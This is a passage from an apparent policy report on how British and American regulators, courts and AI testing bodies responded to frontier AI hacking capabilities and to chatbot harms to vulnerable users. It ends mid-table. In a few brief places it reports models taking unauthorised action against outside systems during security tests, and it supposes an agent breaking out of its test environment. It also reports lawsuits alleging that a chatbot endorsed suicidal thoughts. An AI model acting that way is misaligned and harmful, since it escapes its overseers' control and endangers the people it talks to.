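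A footnote said the authorities did not intend to introduce new expectations. *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, nevertheless describes the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expected firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored the advice would break no new rule, but its supervisors could ask it to explain why its precautions were adequate under existing ones.

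The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* gave a fuller account, and this time it relied heavily on the institute. It included a chart made from the institute's data and described the institute's tests of both Mythos and GPT-5.5. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, also restored the missing caution that the tests had included no active defenders and did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets.

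The committee then worked out what the results could mean for banks, which the institute had not tried to do. It was especially concerned about software fixes. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had fixed 423 bugs in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate, as companies began using frontier models to search their own code for bugs. A bank facing that many fixes must test each one and install it without breaking anything else. If it hurries, it may cause the outage it was trying to prevent, even if criminals never get hold of such a model.

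The committee considered three scenarios. In the most favourable, defenders stay ahead but must make constant repairs. In the middle scenario, large firms cope, but an attack or emergency shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts several of them at once. In the worst, attackers gain access quickly, firms adapt slowly, and known but unfixed weaknesses accumulate until an attack could spread through payments and trading.

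| Body | Part in the response | Power over banks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Measured what the models could do | None |
| NCSC | Advised organisations on defence | None of its own |
| CMORG | Brought firms and authorities together; issued guidance in June | None |
| Bank of England, including the PRA | Assessed the danger to the financial system; supervises firms' preparations | Rules, supervision and enforcement |
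| FCA | Applies its own resilience rules to the firms it supervises | Rules, supervision and enforcement |
| Treasury | Leads on the sector's resilience; decides which suppliers count as critical | Can propose laws and bring suppliers under the regulators' powers |

### How the results reached the regulators

The institute does not appear to have formally referred its April results to the Bank. The Bank's July report linked to pages on the institute's public website, as did Andrew Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), addressed to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Bailey also wrote that the institute had taken part in CMORG's May meeting and that the Bank could draw on the institute's "guidance and expertise". He did not mention any agreement to share results or any private notice before publication. The regulators seem to have learned of the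 findings from published material and then discussed them with the people who produced them.

The Bank might have acted without the institute. Bailey wrote that the Bank had concentrated on the problem since Mythos appeared, and City AM reported that in the same week of April the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned the heads of large American banks. Anthropic's announcement was alarming, but a developer has a commercial interest in how powerful its model seems, and the Bank was deciding how much work to demand from hundreds of firms. The institute, which had no commercial interest in the model, gave the Bank measurements and explained what they did not prove.

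Publication was enough because the main results were safe to publish. If testers instead found that a model could reliably break into a program used by most British banks, a public report would help attackers, so the institute would have to warn the software's maker, the NCSC and the Bank of England privately. The staff of these bodies know one another and would probably manage it. It is less clear who would be at fault if the Bank of England received the warning a week late.

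The institute also needs information from banks. In July, the Bank of England launched a forum where the most important British banks and market operators discuss how they use frontier AI to defend their systems, according to its *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026). The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC take part, but the Bank does not list the institute. Yet the institute had said in April that it wanted to track how well AI found weaknesses in real systems, and the banks in the forum were using AI to find them.

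### Why the regulators did not need an AI law

The regulators could respond quickly because their operational resilience rules, in force since 2022, cover disruption from any cause. A bank must list its important business services, such as letting customers make payments. For each one, it must set an impact tolerance, which is the longest a disruption could last before causing intolerable harm to customers or markets. It must also identify the staff, technology and suppliers the service depends on, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in a "severe but plausible" scenario.

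That last phrase connects the institute's tests to banks' legal duties. A fast attack on several weaknesses at once might have seemed far-fetched in 2022. If a model can carry out much of such an attack on its own, the scenario becomes plausible, and banks have to prepare for it even though the rule hasn't changed. Bailey told Hillier that frontier AI "raises the bar" in this way. The institute had no authority to make that judgement, and the Bank could have reached a different one from the same numbers.

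Supervisors can also check what a bank tells them. Under the CBEST programme, security testers attack a firm's systems using intelligence about real attackers. Senior managers are personally responsible for taking reasonable steps to control their part of the business. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes a case in which the PRA found that a manager had failed to take such steps because they relied on a supplier's confirmations, which partly described what the supplier intended to do.

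Regulators have less power over a bank's suppliers than over the bank itself. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 addressed this by creating the critical third parties regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators can then set resilience standards for its services to financial firms, demand information from it and, as a last resort, stop it from supplying those firms. The regulators' detailed rules for designated suppliers took effect in January 2025.

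The regime would have given the regulators little power over Anthropic in April, because a developer does not become a bank's supplier when a criminal uses its model to attack the bank. The regulators could make banks stronger but had no say over whether or when a developer released a model. Bailey repeatedly raised this gap. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026), he restated the Bank's call for stronger international coordination on testing models before wide release.

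The regime could become more relevant as banks start to depend on frontier models to defend themselves. The Financial Policy Committee warned that relying on a handful of AI providers would be a new form of concentration. A developer whose model protected most large banks would be much like a critical supplier, and the Treasury could then bring it within the regulators' powers.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

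In January, three months before Mythos appeared, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, including to process insurance claims and assess credit. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, doubted that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

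City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* reported that the Treasury had not designated any critical suppliers more than a year after gaining the power to do so, and that the MPs had also asked it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Hillier, in *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, accused the government of "dragging its feet". In July Bailey expected the first designations within days. A week after his letter, UK Finance (2026) still described putting the regime into operation as important.

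Sarah Breeden, then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's main criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that the Bank did not accept the description "wait and see" and was taking a proactive approach. She dated the reply 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos. When the committee published it on 16 April, with replies from the Treasury and the FCA, Mythos had become a test case for the dispute over the Bank's approach.

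The regulators responded promptly to the danger from hackers, but the committee's complaint was largely about financial firms' own use of AI. Preparing for attacks does little for someone refused a loan by a faulty model. The Bank did move some way towards the committee on this issue. At the end of June, Breeden signalled for the first time that increasingly capable AI agents would need rules of their own, according to the Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). She said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent took. The principle-based rules worked well against outside attackers, but they assume that someone at the firm is in charge of each decision.

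The committee also asked who was leading, in a letter to the Bank, the FCA and the NCSC on 25 June. Bailey answered that cyber resilience in finance was "inherently a shared responsibility" among regulators, government and the national security authorities. That is accurate, but it would be less useful during an attack, when someone has to decide whether to shut down a service that several banks share.

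### Late November 2026

In November, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA went further than the May advice by opening a joint consultation on guidance for managing cyber risk. They proposed no new rules, but they intend to use the final guidance when they supervise firms and enforce existing requirements. They also propose to make the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework a main benchmark for judging firms. This would give the NCSC's advice more force, since the NCSC cannot compel banks to follow it. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, defended the approach in ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026): "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." He said firms had asked for clarity about what good resilience looked like.

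The FCA reported that October had more cyber incidents than any other month in the past year and a half. That figure does not show how many involved AI, and firms may have become more willing to report incidents.

The Financial Policy Committee judged in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, stronger open models and recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control agents. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) lists the institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations whose security tests had led to models taking unauthorised action against outside systems.

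The Bank also announced tests of the system as a whole. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience stress test would include a frontier AI scenario, and that a December exercise would rehearse how the financial authorities coordinate during simultaneous incidents. The Bank was updating CBEST to reflect what attackers could now do. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks within two years. The MPs had asked for AI stress tests in January 2026, at least a year before the planned test.

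Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Bailey used the press conference to ask for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test models before and after release. He was asking governments to expand the kind of work the institute does, because no financial regulator could do it itself.

### Whether a smaller regulator could have done the same

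A small regulator could have done much of what the authorities did in May. The institute's results were free to read, and the NCSC had written advice that suits almost any organisation. The joint statement was short and contained no new rules, so a few capable officials could have produced something similar for schools or care homes.

The later work needed far more people. Supervisors have to ask each firm for evidence and recognise a poor answer. Others have to run the penetration tests and work out how a failure at one supplier would spread to the rest. The Care Quality Commission could send the NCSC's advice to every doctors' practice in England, but it inspects tens of thousands of providers and has many concerns besides hacking. The practices also have few technical staff to act on the advice.

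Finance has this difficulty on a smaller scale. The Financial Policy Committee expected faster attacks and repairs to put particular strain on firms with fewer resources. The Bank's information-sharing forum admits only institutions whose failure would threaten the financial system, and it has had to approach smaller firms separately.

The regulators also benefited because the tests covered hacking, which banks already regarded as their problem. In a survey the Bank ran before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents put cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the financial system. The institute had done no comparable work on the harms to borrowers and policyholders that the Treasury Committee had raised in January, since ministers had told the institute in 2025 not to focus on bias.

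## Chatbots, mental health and the courts

The Bank of England and the FCA can question a bank that uses a faulty model, but no one has an equivalent role when a person confides in a chatbot at home. By late 2026 the AI Security Institute had measured how often people did this, and regulators in Britain and the United States had powers over parts of the problem. But companies had to answer for particular deaths mainly because parents sued them in American courts.

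### How many people confide in chatbots

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, sampled to match the census. Of these, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, though the report's summary gives the figure as "over a third". If the sample is typical of British adults, the 4% who did so daily represent roughly two million people.

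Two other surveys asked similar questions. Enock and Margetts surveyed users for the Oxford Internet Institute in *Large Language Models in the UK*. Ofcom commissioned surveys of adults and children in August and September 2026 and published the results that November in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*.

| Survey | People asked | Type of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 2,028 people in the UK | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
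| Enock and Margetts | Regular users of AI chatbots and similar tools | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Ofcom, adults | 2,081 adults in Great Britain, of whom 64% used chatbots | Mental health or wellbeing | 8% of users |
| Ofcom, children | 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, of whom 81% used chatbots | Company or someone to talk to | 9% of users |

Ofcom's 8% of adult users is only about 5% of all adults, so the gap between its figure and the institute's is wider than it looks. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Someone who chats to an invented character for company on Sunday evenings would count towards the institute's figure but might not count towards Ofcom's. Because the two bodies asked different questions, comparing their results can't show whether emotional use is rising.

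The institute also looked at what happens when people lose access. It studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. The forum had more than two million members, and during one outage they posted more than 30 times as often as usual. Many described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some said they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities. People complain online when any popular service fails, so the surge alone proves little. The descriptions of withdrawal are more worrying, but they come only from people who chose to post.

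The institute's stronger experiments on human influence were about politics. It measured people's opinions on political issues before and after they discussed them with a model, and found that larger models changed opinions more. Training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger, but also made its claims less accurate. In another experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned roughly as much as people who searched the internet. Models that can change political opinions may also be able to influence depressed teenagers, but these experiments did not test that.

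The report mentions large randomised trials on the effects of human interaction with AI, but its published results on emotional dependence come only from the survey and the Reddit posts. These cannot show whether companion apps make people's mental health worse, which both a regulator deciding whether to restrict an app and a jury deciding whether one harmed a child need to know.

### Ofcom and private conversations

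On 18 December 2025, the same day as the government's factsheet about the institute's findings, Ofcom explained how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Ofcom said the Act covers three kinds of service: those where users share material with one another, search services, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act if it talks only to the person using it, does not search more than one website or database, and cannot produce pornography. A companion app that avoids sexual content could easily meet all three conditions.

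The Act can also treat answers from the same chatbot differently. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from what its model has already learned, and the duties for search results do not cover the second kind of answer. According to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, Ofcom admitted that such chatbots were in a grey area.

Ofcom reached this limit in early 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where Grok had an account and where these images spread. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because users there were not sharing them with one another. For that service, it could only consider whether xAI had adequate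 age checks for pornography. The same day, the data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI, including how xAI had developed Grok. It could examine the developer because data protection law applies wherever a company uses personal data.

Ofcom has also investigated Novi, a company that makes AI companions. Novi's service had between 100,000 and 300,000 British users a month in late 2025, according to *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*, published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The investigation covers whether Novi kept children away from pornography, but not whether a teenager became emotionally attached to one of its characters.

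The government responded fairly quickly once the gap was clear. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) told the opposition on 2 March that "following work with Ofcom" ministers had found that the Act applied unevenly to AI services. The two ministers asked Parliament for a power to bring the remaining AI services under the Act through regulations. This comes close to a successful referral, because a regulator without the power to act worked with a department that could propose that power. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the two Acts that gave ministers new powers over chatbots became law at the end of April.

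The power in the ministers' letter covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the power could cover a chatbot's most dangerous messages. But a chatbot can legally encourage dependence, or agree for months with everything a depressed man says about himself.

Ministers went further for children. In June, Liz Kendall, then science and technology secretary, announced a ban on chatbots that offer sexualised content to under-18s (*Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*). She held back from banning therapy apps because some might be beneficial. In July her department published *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which promised mandatory breaks for under-18s using chatbots. Ministers would also consider banning children from certain chatbots if other safeguards against harmful mental health advice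 were not enough. The department said the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most. It named the health department, NHS England, the MHRA and an expert panel as partners in its plans for chatbots, but not the AI Security Institute, which was part of the department until that month.

On 24 November 2026, Ofcom still described the new duties as plans. Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update* reported that Burnham's government had kept its predecessor's timetable and that the first child safety changes were due before Parliament in December. The department had promised the remaining regulations within a year of its July paper. According to its *Transparency notice* (2026), Ofcom has been doing its own research on chatbot services.

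### How the MHRA decides what counts as a medical device

The MHRA's guidance, *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* (2026), treats mental health software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and it works in a complex way. The maker must then show that it is safe and effective. Modern chatbots are complex, so whether one counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. In examples from PharmiWeb, a trade news site, describing an app as one that "helps identify anxiety disorders" probably gives it a medical purpose, while saying that it "promotes mindfulness" may not.

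Makers cannot avoid medical device rules simply by adding a disclaimer. In *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, its guidance on software that writes up medical consultations, the MHRA rejects a general statement such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in advertising. The rules can also keep a product off the market before it harms anyone. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on people's health records, in the United States but not in Britain or the EU. The company said it had to work through additional compliance measures first (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*).

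The test works badly when the medical purpose comes from the user. Ofcom's survey suggests that about one in twelve adult chatbot users seeks help with mental health or wellbeing, but the developer of an ordinary chatbot may not have offered such help. A company must prove that its app works if it sets out to treat depression, but not if depressed people use its companion app instead, so a cautious firm could reasonably decide not to mention depression.

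There is still a good argument for keeping the test, because if the MHRA were responsible for everything that unhappy people use for comfort, it would have to regulate diaries and meditation tapes. The July plans did not change its remit, which covers chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. They added that the agency was reviewing how to regulate AI in healthcare and would respond to recommendations later in the year. Meanwhile, the MHRA has published advice for people choosing mental health apps, some of which count only as wellbeing or lifestyle products, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance for people using mental health apps*.

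### The FDA and the FTC

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on intended use. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had yet authorised. The panel considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then versions sold without a prescription or used by children. Members advised on what evidence makers should supply and how to monitor such devices after release.

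The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, and it concerned makers who seek the agency's permission. Makers of companion apps and general chatbots usually do not seek it. The FDA also has a long-standing policy of not enforcing device rules against low-risk products that only promote general wellness.

ChatGPT Health tested the FDA's approach in 2026. OpenAI says that the product does not diagnose illness or check symptoms. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argued in May that OpenAI had plausibly chosen this description to avoid the legal definition of a medical device, and that a maker's claims about intended use are not enough to escape FDA regulation. Americans could already use the product by then.

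The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could investigate chatbots without settling whether they were medical. In September 2025 it ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, made money from users' engagement and enforced age limits. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing.

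The UK institute has to ask the same companies to cooperate, whereas the FTC can compel them to answer. But an inquiry of this kind usually leads to a report, and any enforcement requires a separate case. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, its findings on chatbots would appear in 2029.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

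Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before and after running the company. Garcia claimed that the app was defective and that its makers had failed to warn of its dangers. She also brought claims for negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices.

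Her defect claims depended on whether the app counted as a product. American law often makes the maker of a defective product strictly liable, which means the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the case because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about design faults, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is workable for age checks but harder to apply to a character that tells a lonely boy it loves him, because the company designed the character to be affectionate and the affection consists of words. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users'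 free speech rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

An appeal court might have settled both questions. Its ruling would also have mattered to legislators and regulators, because an American law that controls what a chatbot may say to adults could be unconstitutional if the chatbot's words are protected speech.

The parties settled before that could happen. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed the settlement included all the defendants in Garcia's case, and that they had also settled four other cases. Parents had brought the cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the companies did not disclose the terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. JURIST's *Google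 and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. Conway's reasoning does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family argued that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If proven, this would help show that a safer design was possible.

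On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards, including by making emergency services easier to reach. In court it disputed the claims, and in November 2025 it argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT.

Similar lawsuits soon followed. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the cases.

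Nearly a year after the Raines sued, the judge had only begun to plan how the litigation would proceed. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) reported that the claimants' lawyers expected the number of cases to rise from about two dozen to at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether its answers are protected speech, was probably some way off.

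### What lawsuits can and cannot do

The courts gave the families several things that regulators could not have given them. Ofcom's fines go to the government, but a court can order a company to pay the family. Claimants can also question employees under oath about internal documents to find out what the company knew and which safeguards it rejected.

Ofcom could correctly say that Parliament had not given it power over certain chatbot conversations. Judge Conway had no chatbot law to apply, but she still had to rule on the companies' request to dismiss the case, so she used ordinary product liability law.

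Courts can act quickly when someone is in immediate danger and the remedy is simple. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. The following week a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). By then the Raine case had been in the same court system for more than seven months.

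Several courts may also consider the same events. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A California state court is considering whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal court is considering whether it contributed to his. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the federal judge refused to wait for the state case because he doubted that it would settle everything. Two juries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

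Most harm from chatbots will never lead to a lawsuit. A parent who finds months of chatbot messages on a dead child's phone has evidence and a reason to sue, but a man who has stopped seeing his friends because he prefers a companion app may not think he has been harmed. If chatbots mainly cause mild harm to very many people, a regulator with survey data would notice it long before a court did.

Families in England have less reason to sue than families in California. When a child dies through someone else's fault, English law sets a fixed sum for the parents' bereavement, which was £15,120 in 2025. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main product liability law, covers software that people download or use online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

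In England and Wales, coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths without needing a claimant to bring a case. They can demand evidence, but they cannot award compensation or find anyone legally liable. In the March letter, Hanson and Levitt proposed that coroners should tell Ofcom within five working days when a child aged five or over dies, unless the child's online data is clearly irrelevant. Ofcom could then order companies to preserve the data, which would help the coroner and any family that later decided to sue.

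Settlements pay families sooner and spare them a trial in which the company's lawyers may go through their child's private messages. They are less useful to everyone else, because documents often stay confidential and a company can pay to avoid a ruling that would help the next family. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasted Character AI and Google with social media firms that were then preparing for trial.

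Lawsuits may change a company's behaviour without a ruling. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, while Garcia's case was still running. Both companies were also under pressure from the press and politicians, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

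### Institute findings as evidence

Garcia and the Raines both sued before the institute published its survey. Garcia settled about three weeks after the government's factsheet appeared, so the findings can have had little influence on her case. The cases against OpenAI are still open, and an expert witness could cite the survey in them.

The report would be most useful for showing what a company should have expected. A developer generally has to warn of dangers it knew or should have known about. After a government body reported that a third of people used AI for emotional purposes, a developer could hardly claim that such use was rare. The report helps the Raines less, because Adam died eight months before it came out.

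The survey would be poor evidence that a particular chatbot harmed a particular person, because it measured how often people used AI and did not test whether they were worse off. The institute also does not name the models or companies in its published test results, so a claimant could not use them to show that ChatGPT performed worse than its competitors.

The institute's unpublished results might matter more. If it tested a model and warned the developer that the model encouraged vulnerable users to depend on it, an American claimant could ask the court to make the developer hand over the warning. This might be the strongest evidence in the case. The prospect of disclosure might also make developers reluctant to let the institute test their models. The institute could reduce the risk of disclosure by agreeing with developers in advance how they may use and keep its results, but a court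 could still order them to hand the results over.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings inform policy and the institute's daily work with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. The factsheet does not list litigation among these uses. It describes regulators separately, as bodies that can respond flexibly to how people use AI.

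### Whether anyone chose to leave this to the courts

No British minister appears to have decided that the courts should deal with emotional dependence on chatbots. Parliament had spent most of the years before the Online Safety Act debating social media, and passed it less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The MHRA's test comes from medical device law. When ministers narrowed the institute's remit in 2025, the institute kept its work on human influence. Each body had a defensible reason for its limits, but together those limits left out many private conversations between troubled people and chatbots that make no medical claims.

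The institute cited "recent high-profile cases of harm" as a reason for studying emotional dependence. If it had lawsuits such as Garcia's in mind, they helped prompt the research. In finance, by contrast, the institute published its measurements first and the regulators then drew on them.

California's legislators chose to rely partly on the courts. Under a state law in force since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also regularly remind users they know to be children to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Someone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Britain also plans to require breaks, but its July plans for chatbots did not propose a new right for families to sue. If a company ignores the rules, a British family will probably have to complain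 to Ofcom and hope that it investigates.

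## The US centre for AI testing and the federal regulators

The FDA and the FTC began to address chatbots under existing laws. The centre at NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute tests the models behind the chatbots, but its remit directs it towards weapons and hacking. Since 2025 the Trump administration has narrowed that remit and renamed the centre twice. During 2026 White House officials took over much of the control the Commerce Department had.

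### From safety to "demonstrable risks"

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, under President Joe Biden. The department wanted it to help develop standards for testing AI models and identifying AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study AI's emerging risks and known effects. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), its job was to understand the risks inherent in AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them. That was broad enough to include discrimination or privacy, if the staff had chosen to work on them.

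Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced this remit on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and listed new duties for the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. These would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

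The word "demonstrable" probably rules out dangers that testers cannot yet show in an experiment. Bias is fairly easy to demonstrate, but it falls outside because the capability must also threaten national security. The words "such as" leave the list open, so an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company's computers could still count as a cyber risk.

Lutnick also told the centre to compare American systems with foreign ones, to look for back doors in models from rival countries, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This last duty can conflict with testing, because a finding that an American model is unsafe gives foreign regulators an argument for regulating it. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found it somewhat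 contradictory to hold AI systems to national security standards while promising innovators that these standards would not limit them.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the order that led to the centre's latest name, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The order required the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by 12 October news reports were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by lawyers on Mondaq, concludes that the order changed the government's vocabulary but not the law, since the new term covers whatever an existing statute defines as AI.

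The centre's remit hardly changed when it was renamed. NIST now lists the same duties with "SI" in place of "AI", and the limit to demonstrable risks remains. The list of partners no longer includes NIST's own Information Technology Laboratory, which produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies in any sector can use to manage harms including bias. The laboratory may have been dropped only to shorten the text, since the centre still works with "NIST organizations" in general.

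### The centre's partners in government

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, known as TRAINS. The founding members came from these parts of government:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
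- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research.

The taskforce's members agreed to develop evaluation methods together, assess risks jointly and run exercises in which testers attack a system as an enemy would. The agreed work covered subjects from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure. The taskforce gave the institute access to knowledge it could not have built up itself. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, employ people who design nuclear weapons, whom a measurement agency has no reason to hire.

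Every founding member of the taskforce worked on defence, security or research. The health department's representative was the National Institutes of Health, not the FDA. Much of the taskforce's work would be too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many joint tests it has run. A regulator outside the taskforce would learn of a finding only if a member passed it on.

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements do not give banking regulators or the FDA the right to see the results.

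Its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, deals more directly with everyday uses of AI. The two bodies signed it in March 2026 to support USAi, a platform on which federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The centre helps GSA and the agencies measure how well a system performs, how secure it is and whether it works in the tasks staff actually do. They also plan guidelines for checking a system before an agency uses it, and tools for measuring it afterwards.

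This agreement covers AI systems after their release. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so it could use the centre's methods to test whether an AI system ranks patients' messages sensibly. But the government takes part only as a customer. If the FDA uses the platform, it will learn how to judge the software its own staff work with. A private hospital that buys the same software will get no protection from the agreement unless GSA publishes its findings.

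NIST also announced in February 2026 that the centre would hold listening sessions, starting that April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. The sessions might have brought the centre together with the sector regulators, but they were about adoption rather than harm to customers, and some firms would presumably have named regulation as one of the barriers.

### What the existing agencies kept

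In December 2025 Trump ordered his officials to prepare a single national policy for AI, largely to stop the states from writing their own rules. He claimed in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that his administration had already made progress by updating federal regulations to remove barriers. In March 2026 the White House published the resulting framework, which advised Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in the fields they knew, and industry would lead on standards.

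Britain had made a similar choice in its 2023 white paper. The approach works in either country only if existing agencies have the staff and the will to act. The table lists some of the federal bodies involved and shows whether the remit Lutnick announced in 2025 named them, or their parent department, as partners of the centre.

| Problem | Federal body | Main powers | Named as a partner in 2025 |
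|---|---|---|---|
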